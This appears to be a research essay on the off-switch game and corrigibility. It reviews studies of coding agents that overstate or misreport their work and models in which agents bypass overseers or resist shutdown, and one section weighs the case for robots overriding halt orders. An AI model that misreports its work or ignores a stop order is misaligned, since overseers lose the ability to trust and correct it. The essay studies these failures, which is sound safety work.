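When the robot and the overseer share a payoff, the robot has nothing to gain by lying to an overseer who uses the truth well. If she knows what they would lose by stopping, she picks the option that is best for both of them, so a false report can only lead her to an equal or worse one. Benavoli and colleagues prove a matching result for messages from the person to the robot. In their game, she tells the robot her preferences, and honesty is always best for her because the robot uses her message to serve her.

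They note an exception when the overseer's own judgment is noisy, because she can then sometimes do better in a single round by misleading the robot. They expect honesty to work better over many rounds, but leave the proof for later work.

A robot that reports to an imperfect overseer has a similar incentive to misreport. Suppose she suspects agents of exaggerating and halves every cost they report. She counts an honest report of 10 as 5, so she halts a garbled move that she should have let finish, and the company loses 4 points. An agent that cares only about the company's payoff would report 14, which she would halve to 7, and she would correctly let the move finish. If she discovers the exaggeration, she has good reason to discount the reports even more. So a common payoff guarantees honest reports only when the overseer weighs them correctly.

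Nayebi gives the agent a separate reward for honesty instead of relying on a common payoff. The reward is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 if any of it is false, and its weight is so large that no gain on the task can make up for a lie. Only deferring to the person and keeping the switch usable have larger weights. The agent therefore tells the truth even if its task objective is faulty.

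An agent that says nothing also scores +1, so this rule forbids lies but not omissions. Forbidding lies is enough in the records example, because an agent that wants to finish will send the warning whenever it is true, to get permission to continue. If it stays silent, the overseer can conclude that stopping costs nothing and halt a garbled move. She therefore gets the full 6.5 from an agent that wants to finish but can't lie, as long as she knows it can see the cost.

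It is difficult to train an agent to have such a reward. Nayebi shows that if the agent learns its rewards only approximately, the chance that it lies or breaks another of the safety rules is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. To keep those errors small, someone has to judge accurately, across many training cases, whether the agent's statements were true. When a statement is about the harm from stopping, that person has to know what would have happened if the job had been left half-finished.

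### How accurately do agents report on their work?

Several studies from 2026 compare what AI agents say about their work with records of what the agents did. These studies test whether an overseer can rely on an agent's account of a job in progress, though none of them measures reports about the cost of stopping.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Most of the claims they studied in detail overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside work it really had done. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on a live system, but the health check it relied on had tested an older version. An overseer deciding whether to halt a migration could easily receive a report with the same kind of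 mistake.

Agents also conceal gaps in their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and say how they had gone about it. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It admitted this in only about a fifth of those runs. In the rest, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs had misleading reports.

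*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected reports of agent failures from users. In 10.3% of these failures, the agent gave a false account of what it had done, and in 3.2% it gave a false account of its working environment, which would include whether the old database still holds the customers' records. This suggests that agents misdescribe the systems they work on less often than their own actions, though users may be less likely to notice those errors.

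Most of these errors make the work look better than it is, so they affect the overseer's decisions in the same way as exaggerating what would be lost by stopping. This can happen whatever the agent wants, and Smyth and colleagues count a report as misleading without making any claim about the agent's intent.

Routine reports also leave a lot out. Across 5,851 programming sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that an agent's summary mentioned about one in eleven of its actions. The share was no different in sessions that a person later had to correct, so a sparse summary is little evidence that a session needs correcting.

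Coding agents usually know more than they report. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,799 questions about the state of 37 programming tasks, such as what had failed and what risks remained. A reader with only the agents' reports could answer 52% of them, but the agents answered 94% correctly when asked directly. An overseer is therefore more likely to learn what would be lost by stopping if they ask that specific question than if they rely on a progress update.

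The 94% is probably the best case. The researchers questioned a separate copy of the agent, so the answers couldn't affect the original agent's work. An agent that would rather finish has more reason to slant its answer when it knows the overseer is deciding whether to halt it.

### Checking a reported cost

A report stops being cheap talk once the overseer can check it, most obviously against the agent's logs. Yang and colleagues built an automated checker that compares each claim in a report with the log of the work before it. It caught 87% of the false claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the true ones. A model given the same logs and simply asked to look for false claims caught 60%.

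Suppose the checker did as well on claims about stopping, the faulty agent always reported a high cost, and the overseer believed only the reports that the checker didn't flag. In the records example, the average payoff would rise from 5 to about 6.3, close to the 6.5 that an honest agent achieves. But if only one stop in twenty were costly, the harm from false reports that got past the checker would exceed the benefit of the true ones, and the overseer should still ignore the agent's reports.

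Logs also have gaps. In 56 of the 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected, the records weren't enough to establish what state the work had been in. An agent trying to get past a checker, which the agents in the study weren't, could choose claims that can't be checked against the logs. Reading the logs by eye doesn't make up for this. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a reader with everything that had appeared on the agent's terminal could answer 74% of the questions, while one who also had the agent's full internal record could answer 93%.

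The overseer can more safely measure the cost without the agent's help. In the records example, the overseer could count the customers in the old system through an account that the agent can't alter. If the count falls as the copying proceeds, the system is deleting records and stopping will be costly. With a camera or a load sensor on the shelf, the warehouse operator would have known about the bracket. This works well for facts about a database or a shelf, but less well for costs that depend on other people, such as whether the sales team has already started using the new system.

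The company can also work out the costs of stopping before the job starts, by listing what a halt would leave behind at each stage. Engineers can test the list by halting trial runs partway through on a copy of the data. This gives them evidence about stopping that the overseer of a live job never gets if she believes every warning.

Listing the costs early also exposes an agent that wants to run regardless of them, because its incentives change once the job is under way. Before the start, a high cost of stopping is a reason for the overseer not to begin, so the agent would rather understate it. Halfway through, a high cost is a reason to let the agent finish, so the agent would rather exaggerate it. If the overseer holds the agent to its original figure, the agent can't understate the cost to get started and then exaggerate it to keep running.

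But she can't treat every new warning as a lie, because jobs go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and the deletions in the old system might be one of them. When a warning isn't on the list and she can't check it another way, she has to decide how much to trust the agent.

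## Does the zero still hold when waiting takes time or the work goes on for many steps?

The zero survives both changes, since it is only a point on a scale. But the payoff table also contains two equations that no change of scale can justify:

- Stopping after a wait is as good as stopping at once. Both score 0.
- Acting after approval is as good as acting at once. Both score U_a.

Together they mean that waiting changes only who decides. Theorem 1 depends on both, because its proof gives deferring the same payoff as acting at once when the action is good, and the same payoff as stopping at once when it is bad.

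Rescaling can't make two different payoffs in the same state equal. If stopping has a payoff of −4 now and −12 after a wait, a designer can add 4 to get 0 and −8, or add 12 to get 8 and 0, but can't make both payoffs zero.

### What a question costs

In the simplest case where both equations fail, waiting lowers the payoff by w, whichever answer the overseer gives. As in the earlier case where answering took two days of her time, the robot does best to ask only if Δ is larger than w. In the records example with a stopping cost of 4, this means asking only if the wait loses the company less than one day of staff work.

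For bell-curve beliefs with a standard deviation of 10, the formula for Δ with a rational overseer gives these limits:

| Cost of waiting (w) | Largest average advantage of continuing at which the robot still asks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 |
| 4 | It never asks |

If V averages zero, the average advantage of continuing equals the loss from stopping. A wait that lowers the payoff by half a point is then enough to end deference on any job where the loss from stopping is more than about 12.6 points. A small delay therefore discourages asking most on the jobs where stopping loses the most. The limits are the same when continuing looks bad on average, except that a robot past the limit stops itself without asking.

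*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which a system passes a case to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Being unsure is not enough, because the expert may do no better. For instance, the records agent's overseer doesn't know whether the old system deletes what it copies, so asking her that would take up her time without settling the question.

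*PACT* (2026) trains a robot assistant with a similar rule. The robot asks when its estimate of the need to ask is greater than the loss from interrupting the person divided by the loss from acting wrongly. In the records example, going ahead would be wrong half the time and would then lose 2 days (−6 instead of −4), so this rule also gives a limit of one day.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step the agent acts or asks, and at the same time the overseer decides whether to trust it or check. She can correct the agent only if it asks and she checks. Both players lose a little for each question and check, and a lot for each unsafe action. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe way of working together exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and that neither player acting alone can then reduce the losses from questions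 and checks without giving up safety.

They tested this in a simulated grid where an agent had learned an efficient route before lava appeared on it. The penalty is 0.1 for a question, another 0.1 for a check and 50 for stepping into lava, so a checked question is worthwhile on its own if it removes more than a 1 in 250 chance of lava. The overseer in this test knows only which moves are dangerous and picks a safe one at random. As the players learned, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the share of steps with a question or a check fell from about half to 28%.

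In a second test, two language models played the agent and the overseer in 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The test shows that agents can learn to ask selectively when asking carries a given penalty. It doesn't show how large the penalty should be with a human overseer, because no people took part. The right penalty depends on how long she takes to answer and what happens in the meantime.

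### When the answer comes late

Suppose that the payoff for halting the records agent falls from −4 to −12 while the overseer decides, perhaps because staff start editing customer records in both systems. If she had answered at once, she would have halted a garbled move, since −4 is better than −6. By the time she answers, halting is worse than letting the garbled move finish, so she lets it finish. Deferring then averages 0, the same as acting without asking. Her judgment is sound throughout, but asking her no longer prevents a garbled move, and if waiting lowers the payoff at all, the agent does better to act without asking.

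The result is worse if she doesn't notice the change, because she then halts the garbled move as if the loss were still 4, and deferring averages (6 − 12)/2 = −3.

If the payoff for stopping falls while the robot waits, that can also be a reason to stop without asking. Suppose finishing is worth either 0 or −10, with equal probability, and stopping now is worth −4. If stopping were still worth −4 after the wait, asking would average −2, which is better than stopping at once (−4) or finishing regardless (−5). If it falls to −12 during the wait, the human lets both kinds of job finish and asking averages −5, so the robot should stop immediately.

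Approval can also be worth less when it comes late. Suppose the records have to be in place by Monday morning, and each day's delay reduces the value of an accurate move but not of a halted one. Half of the moves are accurate, so asking stops being worthwhile once the delay cuts their value from 6 days to less than 4.

Waiting can also reduce the loss from stopping. An agent that uses the wait to finish the current batch, so that no record is left half-copied, might cut that loss from 4 days to 2. Asking then gains 2 days instead of 1.

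The timing of the question also matters. Before the move begins, stopping loses no time, but asking the overseer gains nothing because nobody yet knows whether the copying will be accurate. Suppose she can tell once a tenth of the records have moved, and that the time lost by stopping rises steadily from 0 days at the start to 4 days at the halfway point. Asking at one tenth then gains 2.6 days, compared with 1 day at halfway. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* treats such choices as an optimal-stopping problem, which means choosing when to stop collecting information and commit. Waiting may bring evidence about whether the agent needs help, but the agent may take an irreversible step first.

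Time also gives the robot other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the overseer's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their game. With other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself whether to stop. Suppose the records agent can check its own copying as it works, but by the time it knows the result, stopping has a payoff of −5. If it carries on and stops itself when the copy is garbled, its average payoff is (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5. If asking the overseer lowers the payoff by 0.8, deferring to her averages only 0.2. The agent therefore has a reason to keep her out of the decision, even though she would have made it correctly.

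### When another agent is working too

With a second agent, waiting can lower the payoff even if the overseer answers instantly. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies two agents that share one overseer and choose simultaneously whether to act, wait or switch off. In its example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can approve or cancel any campaign whose agent waits. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, so the joint profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would.

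Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true profits but is noisily rational, with β = 1.

Agrawal and colleagues derive that a single agent with a noisily rational overseer should defer exactly when the absolute value of the average advantage of continuing is at most σ²/(2β). Here that limit is 0.5. Each agent's average advantage is just below the limit, so each would wait if the other had switched off, because waiting is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48.

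When both agents are active, both launch without asking. If one waits, the manager can run only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting. If the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. By their own estimates, both would do better if both waited, with the first getting 0.39 and the second 0.40. The agents choose at the same time, and each launches to prevent a decision that the manager might get wrong.

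Setting the payoff for switching off to zero again causes no problem. When the second campaign is running, switching the first agent off scores whatever the second campaign earns, and subtracting that amount from every payoff makes the score zero again. The advantage of continuing is then what the first campaign adds to the second. It averages 0.384 with a variance of 0.32, so the limit drops to 0.16 and the agent is well past it.

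If the two profits added up, the other agent's profit would cancel out of every comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that would each defer alone then also defer together, however many there are. Small departures from simple addition can change this result. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait if it were alone, but a fixed bonus of 0.15 when both agents act takes it past the limit of 0.5. Two agents could easily be in this position if one is moving a company's customer records and the other its invoices, since invoices are of little use in a system that lacks the customers.

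In an earlier paper on two agents, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) show how hard such cases are to predict. When the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, they found cases in which an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational. They also note that with one agent removed, the payoffs can always be scaled so that one payoff is zero, which recovers the original game.

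### A hundred rounds

In a single round, a robot that does nothing and a robot that shuts down are in the same position, so zero can stand for both. Freedman and Gleave give the robot 100 rounds and let it idle, which ends the round but leaves the robot running. Its two other actions are worth −1 and 1 each time it takes them, but it doesn't know their values. In the first round it proposes the action worth −1, and the overseer tells it to shut down.

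The robot correctly concludes that this action isn't worth taking. If the game ended there, it would shut down. But 99 rounds remain, so it does better to idle and propose the other action in the next round. If it thinks that action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, staying on is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, compared with 0 for shutting down. The robot disobeys because it aims to serve her and knows it may still be useful.

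They fix this by giving the overseer a third answer, "wait", which tells the robot to drop the proposal but stay on. She says "wait" if something else the robot could do would help, and "shut down" only if nothing else would. A robot that trusts her answer then has no reason to stay on after an order to shut down.

The overseer has to judge much more here than in the original game. There she judges one proposal, but here an order to shut down is a verdict on everything the robot might do later. The robot also has to be sure that she pressed the right button. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that she meant "wait" and the other action is good, staying on is worth about 0.99 and shutting down is still worth 0. Freedman and Gleave observe that the disobedient robot doesn't go ahead with the action she rejected. It idles and asks about something else, which is much less alarming than disabling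 the switch to finish the job.

Freedman and Gleave's other suggestion is to ask about every small step. They describe a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, which would be safe but practically useless.

The value of future work counts toward the advantage of continuing if and only if stopping the robot ends that work. Suppose the records agent has later jobs worth 3 days. If the switch only pauses the agent, the overseer halts a garbled move and the later jobs go ahead, so deferring averages 1 + 3 = 4. If the switch retires the agent, halting a garbled move also ends the later jobs. Halting then totals −4, while letting the move finish totals −6 + 3 = −3, so the overseer lets it finish. Deferring averages 3, the same as bypassing her. Scoring retirement as zero is fine if the designer adds the lost 3 days to the value of carrying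 on, but a designer who copies the zero and looks only at the current job leaves them out.

In the repeated game studied by Tong, "off" lasts for only one round, so switching off loses no later work. Overman and Bayati let shutdown be permanent. They show that oversight reduces task performance by a limited amount if each correction is nearly as good as what the agent would have done. But they note that this guarantee covers shutdown only when shutting down is nearly as good as carrying on, which is rarely true of an agent with plenty of useful work ahead.

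Overman and Bayati also analyze a strict version in which the overseer can correct the agent only by shutting it down for good, with a payoff of zero from then on. By acting without asking, the agent gains q times the value of carrying on, where q is the chance that she would have shut it down and the value includes all later work. Suppose the next action loses 5 but later work is worth 40. If q is one half, the agent gains 17.5 by not asking. Overman and Bayati prove that the overseer gains at least as much if carrying on is worth at least as much to her as to the agent. If she puts no value on the later work, she loses 2.5, apart from any time she saves by not being asked. The assumption is therefore most likely to fail when the agent's goals have drifted away from hers.

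Nayebi, who also extends the game to many steps, deliberately treats the agent turning itself off differently from the overseer turning it off. The design penalizes any opening move by the agent that permanently removes future options. This gives the agent a reason not to disable the switch or turn itself off unprompted, but it is not penalized in this way when it waits and the overseer turns it off.

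### Rewards paid at every step

Designers often train agents on a reward for each step, and a run that ends early earns nothing more, so the reward after stopping is zero even though nobody chose that value. Suppose a job takes ten steps with a reward of −1 each, plus 5 for finishing. Finishing totals −5 and stopping at the start totals 0, so the agent does best to stop. Now suppose somebody adds 1 to the reward for every step, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, without changing the job or anything a person would care about. Finishing now totals 5 and stopping still totals 0, so the agent does best to carry on.

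Adding a constant doesn't change the choice when it reaches every option equally. Here it adds 10 to finishing and nothing to stopping, because a stopped run takes no further steps. Any addition above 0.5 per step reverses the choice. To rescale properly, the designer has to give the stopped run the constant for each of the ten steps it missed. Finishing then totals 5 and stopping totals 10, so stopping is still ahead by 5.

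Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version for AIXI, an idealized learning agent that no real computer could run, and for related agents. Such an agent predicts what it will observe next, and its probabilities may add up to less than 1. If it assigns 0.7 to one observation and 0.2 to the only other, the missing probability is 0.1. They interpret this missing part as the probability that the agent never observes anything again, which they call death. They prove that an agent maximizing its expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, even though its design includes no such state or reward.

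Whether the agent avoids death then depends on the range of its other rewards. If they run from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible result, so an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it, as long as some other action has a positive value. If the designer subtracts 1 from these rewards, they run from −1 to 0 and zero becomes the best possible result. If the rewards are strictly negative, the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. For example, an agent that received 0.6 per step would now receive −0.4, and would switch from avoiding death to seeking it. The designer can prevent this by including death in the model as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

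Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a built-in reason to shut itself down once it was capable of doing so, and nobody would have to specify the danger in advance. They concede that an agent bent on destroying itself is also a hazard, and that a safe way for it to do so would be hard to design. They warn against assuming that real agents will behave like their idealized ones.

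AIXI grows more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk, because it can never observe its own death. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance. If being switched off counts as death, a similar agent that has run for a long time with a working off switch would come to expect that nobody will use it.

The grid experiment by Overman and Bayati shows how easily a designer could set up the same problem. Its shared reward consists only of penalties, including 0.05 for each step to encourage speed. The route to the goal takes at least 20 steps, for a total penalty of about 1. The overseer can only substitute a safe move, so the agent has to keep walking. If she could end the run for a payoff of zero, the best plan for both players would be to shut the agent down at the start, because one question and one check would bring a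 penalty of only 0.2.

Their tests with language models avoid this by scoring how each run ends. In the smart-lock task, full success earns 30, a safe exit after checking earns 27 and a halt earns 6. Every run ends exactly once, however many steps it takes, so subtracting 6 from all three scores would set halting to zero without changing the best plan.

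## Should a robot accept being switched off even when stopping is the worse outcome?

An agent's builder has to decide what the agent should do if its overseer orders it to stop and it is confident that stopping would be worse for her. The builder has to decide this long before the overseer has to decide whether to trust the agent's warnings. Carrying on serves her if the agent is right, but if it is wrong, she is left with an agent that ignores its off switch.

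The robot in the off-switch game has no duty to obey, so it obeys only when it expects obeying to be better for the human. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw.

### The case for letting the robot decide

People sometimes give orders that go against their own interests, and the theorem by Milli and colleagues implies that a robot with a correct model of such a person serves her better by sometimes disobeying.

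In simulations, a noisily rational person repeatedly told a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot inferred her preferences from her orders. As it learned, the robot did better for her than a fully obedient one, and it obeyed less and less until it followed only the orders that were best for her. Less rational people gained more from such a robot in the long run, though it learned more slowly from their noisier orders.

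On this view, an order to halt is like any other order. When only the records agent can see the harm from stopping, the overseer's average payoff is 6.5 if the agent bypasses her on the jobs where stopping is harmful and 5.5 if it always waits for her. The plain reading of the optimal policies that Garber and colleagues found is therefore that bypassing her on those jobs benefits her.

If she is careful, obedience can't lose much more than that 1 point. In that example, stopping loses nothing half the time. If it loses more than 12 points the rest of the time, she knows that halting a garbled move is worse on average than finishing it, so she lets every move finish. The agent's private knowledge would then help only by identifying the garbled moves she could halt without loss. Always waiting therefore never loses more than 1.5 points, however much the bad stops lose.

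If the human ignores the loss from stopping, there is no such limit. She then halts every garbled move, and if stopping loses 400 points half the time, an obedient agent does worse than the best plan by an average of 98.5 points per move.

### When the robot is the one in error

That argument requires the robot to be right about the overseer's payoff. In Carey's example, the risky option is worth either 2 or −50 to her. One robot in ten has a sign error and takes this option whatever she orders, so her average payoff is negative.

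With a hard-coded stop, the human can always ask for the safe option, worth 1, and halt any robot that ignores her, which is worth 0. Her average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The zero in that sum comes from Carey's assumption that shutting down neither helps nor harms the human. If stopping instead has a payoff of −c, the average is 0.9 − 0.1c, which reaches zero at c = 9. But half of the robots she halts under this plan are about to do something worth 2. She knows which case she is in, so she can ask for the risky option when it is worth 2 and let the robot take it. When it is worth −50, she can ask for the safe option and halt the one robot in ten that heads for the risky one anyway. If she makes no mistakes, this averages 1.45 − 0.05c.

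| Cost of stopping | Hard-coded: always ask for the safe option | Hard-coded: use what she knows | Not hard-coded: her best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.45 | −1.05 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.05 |
| 29 | −2.0 | 0 | −1.05 |
| 50 | −4.1 | −1.05 | −1.05 |

A hard-coded stop is worth having for an overseer who uses what she knows, as long as stopping is less bad than the disaster it prevents. Beyond that point she wouldn't use it. The danger is that an overseer uses it anyway. If stopping means a loss of 60 and she still halts the faulty robots, she averages −1.55, which is worse than if they had ignored the switch.

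The faulty robot can't correct for its fault because it doesn't know it has one. It reasons just as a sound robot would and concludes that disobeying is good for the human. Carey points out that watching her doesn't help, because a robot with the wrong reward function will not converge on her true preferences.

Milli and colleagues proposed a test for bad models. The robot follows orders for a trial period, and afterwards acts on its own judgment only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still be dangerous. A programming mistake makes it treat two different actions as one, and whenever it tries to take that action, it takes the worse of the two. The person always orders the better one. Because the robot can't tell them apart, its predictions always match the orders, so it ends the trial and from then on always takes the worse action.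 If the better action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down after the trial.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a robot's own reasoning will lead it to defer only if it is uncertain about its objective, is no more confident than its accuracy justifies, and treats a person's intervention as evidence about that objective. An agent that considers its goal settled and expects no benefit from correction will see a halt only as interference. Knowing that people gave it the goal isn't enough, because an agent can know where its goal came from without doubting it when deciding what to do. Carey's faulty robot is uncertain about which case it is in, but this doesn't lead it to defer because it believes the risky option is better in both.

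The same thing can happen with the loss from stopping. Suppose the records agent is unsure whether the copying is accurate, but is certain that halting loses 8, while finishing a garbled move loses only 6. Nothing it could learn about the copying would make halting the right choice, so it treats an order to halt as a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot acting on its best estimate of someone's preferences never follows an order that would be wrong under every set of preferences it considers possible.

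Carey's remedy is a small stop module that engineers can verify and that doesn't depend on how the robot reasons about any particular order to stop. But the rest of the robot must have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and should have a slight incentive to keep it. An obvious way to create that incentive is to reward the robot for being off.

### Rewarding the robot for being off

Rewarding the robot for being off differs from setting the payoff for stopping to zero, though both change the number that the robot attaches to being off. Setting that payoff to zero adds the same amount to the payoffs for halting and finishing, for both players, so every comparison stays the same. The reward raises only the robot's payoff, and only for being off, so the robot and the overseer no longer share a payoff.

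Carey tries a bonus of 100 for switching off. The sound robots then switch themselves off along with the faulty ones, because nothing else is worth as much to them. The overseer's average payoff is zero, or −c if stopping has a payoff of −c.

A smaller bonus can be useful. Suppose stopping loses 8 days of staff work, and the records agent's overseer ignores that loss. Waiting for her averages −1 and bypassing her averages 0, so the agent bypasses her. If the agent gets a bonus for ending up switched off, it will wait for her once the bonus exceeds 2, since it collects the bonus half the time. If the bonus exceeds 14, the agent switches itself off immediately, and the company loses 8 days on every move.

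With a bonus between those limits, the agent obeys, and her mistaken halts lose an average of one day of staff work per move. Some designers might consider that loss acceptable. But the bonus changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so they can't defend it by arguing that the zero on a scale is arbitrary.

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, examines utility indifference, a design that sets the robot's payoff for shutdown case by case so that the robot expects to score as much by shutting down as by carrying on. The robot therefore ignores what would be lost by stopping, and only the overseer weighs it. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that none of the designs they considered met all of their requirements, and left the problem open.

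### Ranking the stop order above the task

Some recent proposals don't require the robot to share the overseer's payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to make an agent accept shutdown whatever its goal is. The off-switch game's result, by contrast, requires an agent that already tries to maximize what is good for a person, and building one is a difficult open problem.

Nayebi's agent puts the most weight on waiting for the overseer and the least on the task, so it waits no matter how much would be lost by stopping or how poor the overseer's judgment is.

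To choose the weights, the designer needs a limit on how large the task payoffs can be, including losses from stopping. In the simplest version, if every outcome is worth between −10 and 10 points and the task has a weight of 1, a weight of 43 on waiting can be enough. If a stop can lose 400 points, the weight has to be about 1,600. The designer needs to know the most that any stop could lose, but not how much a particular stop will lose.

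Nayebi suggests that designers can keep payoffs within a limit by scaling them or by clipping them, and treats the two as equivalent. Scaling every payoff by the same factor is harmless, but clipping can make unequal payoffs equal. If −1 is the lowest payoff allowed, halting, worth −4, and finishing a garbled move, worth −6, both become −1. The agent would still wait for the overseer, but it would have no reason to tell her which was worse.

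A similar problem affects the version with many steps. Nayebi adds a meter that runs from 0, when people have full control, to 1, when they have lost it. To penalize late shutdowns, a designer can multiply the payoff for being off by one minus the meter reading. At a reading of 0.5, a payoff of 10 becomes 5, as intended. A payoff of 0 stays at 0, so there is no penalty. A payoff of −4 becomes −2, so a late shutdown scores better than an early one. The position of the zero matters here because adding a constant to every payoff would change the rule's effect.

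An agent that waits for its overseer's decision doesn't guarantee her a good result. Nayebi proves this with an example in which acting is worth −2, stopping is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything. The agent meets the requirements for accepting correction, but she ends up with −2. Even if she stopped it every time, she would still get −1.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats the stop command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Non-Archimedean utilities are values that can outrank others by more than any finite amount.

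One way to make an agent do what a person says about shutdown is to give it a fixed bonus for complying. The bonus has to exceed the gap between the best and worst task outcomes, which is 12 points for a records move worth between −6 and 6. But an agent with ten such moves ahead could gain up to 120 points by ignoring the command, so the bonus would have to grow with the number of jobs. An infinite bonus would give every compliant option the same infinite value, so the agent couldn't compare them. Ranking options on two levels avoids both problems. The agent first compares options by whether they comply, and considers the task only when there is a tie.

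The value of shutting down depends on what the person has said. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting and drops it when asked. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat the thing, and the natural explanation for why it drops it is that its preference conditional on the request is different.

With this ranking, the records agent stops when told to, whether stopping loses 4 days or 400. The loss can still affect how it stops. If finishing the current batch and stopping immediately both count as complying, the agent picks whichever leaves the records in better shape. Designers would then have to define what counts as stopping, because an agent that could count finishing the whole move would be able to ignore the off switch in practice.

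Benavoli and colleagues accept that a stop can have bad consequences, but think that people can prepare for them. When someone switches off an aircraft's autopilot, a qualified pilot takes over. Where nobody can take over, the system should go into a safe state. Designers must therefore ensure that the surrounding infrastructure can handle a stop. San Francisco's stalled robotaxis suggest that this can take a lot of work.

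They also assume that the person makes no mistakes about the shutdown command, because it is simple enough to understand. But deciding whether to give the command requires weighing V against c, and the person can get that wrong as easily as any other judgment in the game.

### What each side pays

An agent that always obeys its overseer will switch off even when that is the worse outcome. If it instead relies on its own judgment, it will sometimes be wrong, and the overseer may then be unable to stop it. Which is worse depends on how many agents are faulty and how much harm a faulty one can do.

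In the records example where only the agent sees the loss from halting, obedience loses 1 point per move if the agent is sound. Suppose a faulty agent would do 50 points of damage by carrying on, and the overseer would recognize this and order it to halt. Halting loses 5 points on average, so obeying her saves 45. Obedience is then better on average if more than one agent in 46 is faulty. This threshold rises to one in six if a faulty agent would do only 10 points of damage, and falls to about one in a thousand if it would do 1,000.

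The two sides disagree about the same game partly because they have different systems in mind. Someone thinking of a household assistant may reasonably care most about the value lost to bad orders, while someone thinking of a system that could do enormous damage will want obedience even if faults are very rare. The agent can't settle the matter itself, because a fault may also distort its estimate of its own reliability. Its designers have to decide in advance, using evidence about how often similar agents have failed.

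In Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, an agent has to shut down on request only when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. It shouldn't try to prevent such requests, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad argues that existing solutions impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that it isn't clear agents should accept shutdown in every task. Under this narrower rule, the records agent could ignore a mistaken halt. But something has to recognize when the rule applies, and Carey's faulty robot couldn't, because it counts the disaster as a gain.

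Making stops less harmful reduces the losses on both sides. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, proves that utility indifference benefits the person under conditions that include caution, which "must come for free". Caution here means making sure that a shutdown does no harm. Nayebi's guarantee of benefit also requires stopping to be harmless, at least on average. In the records example, the company could meet that condition by having the old system keep every record until the move is complete. Stopping a garbled copy would then lose nothing, and the agent would know nothing that could justify ignoring the order.
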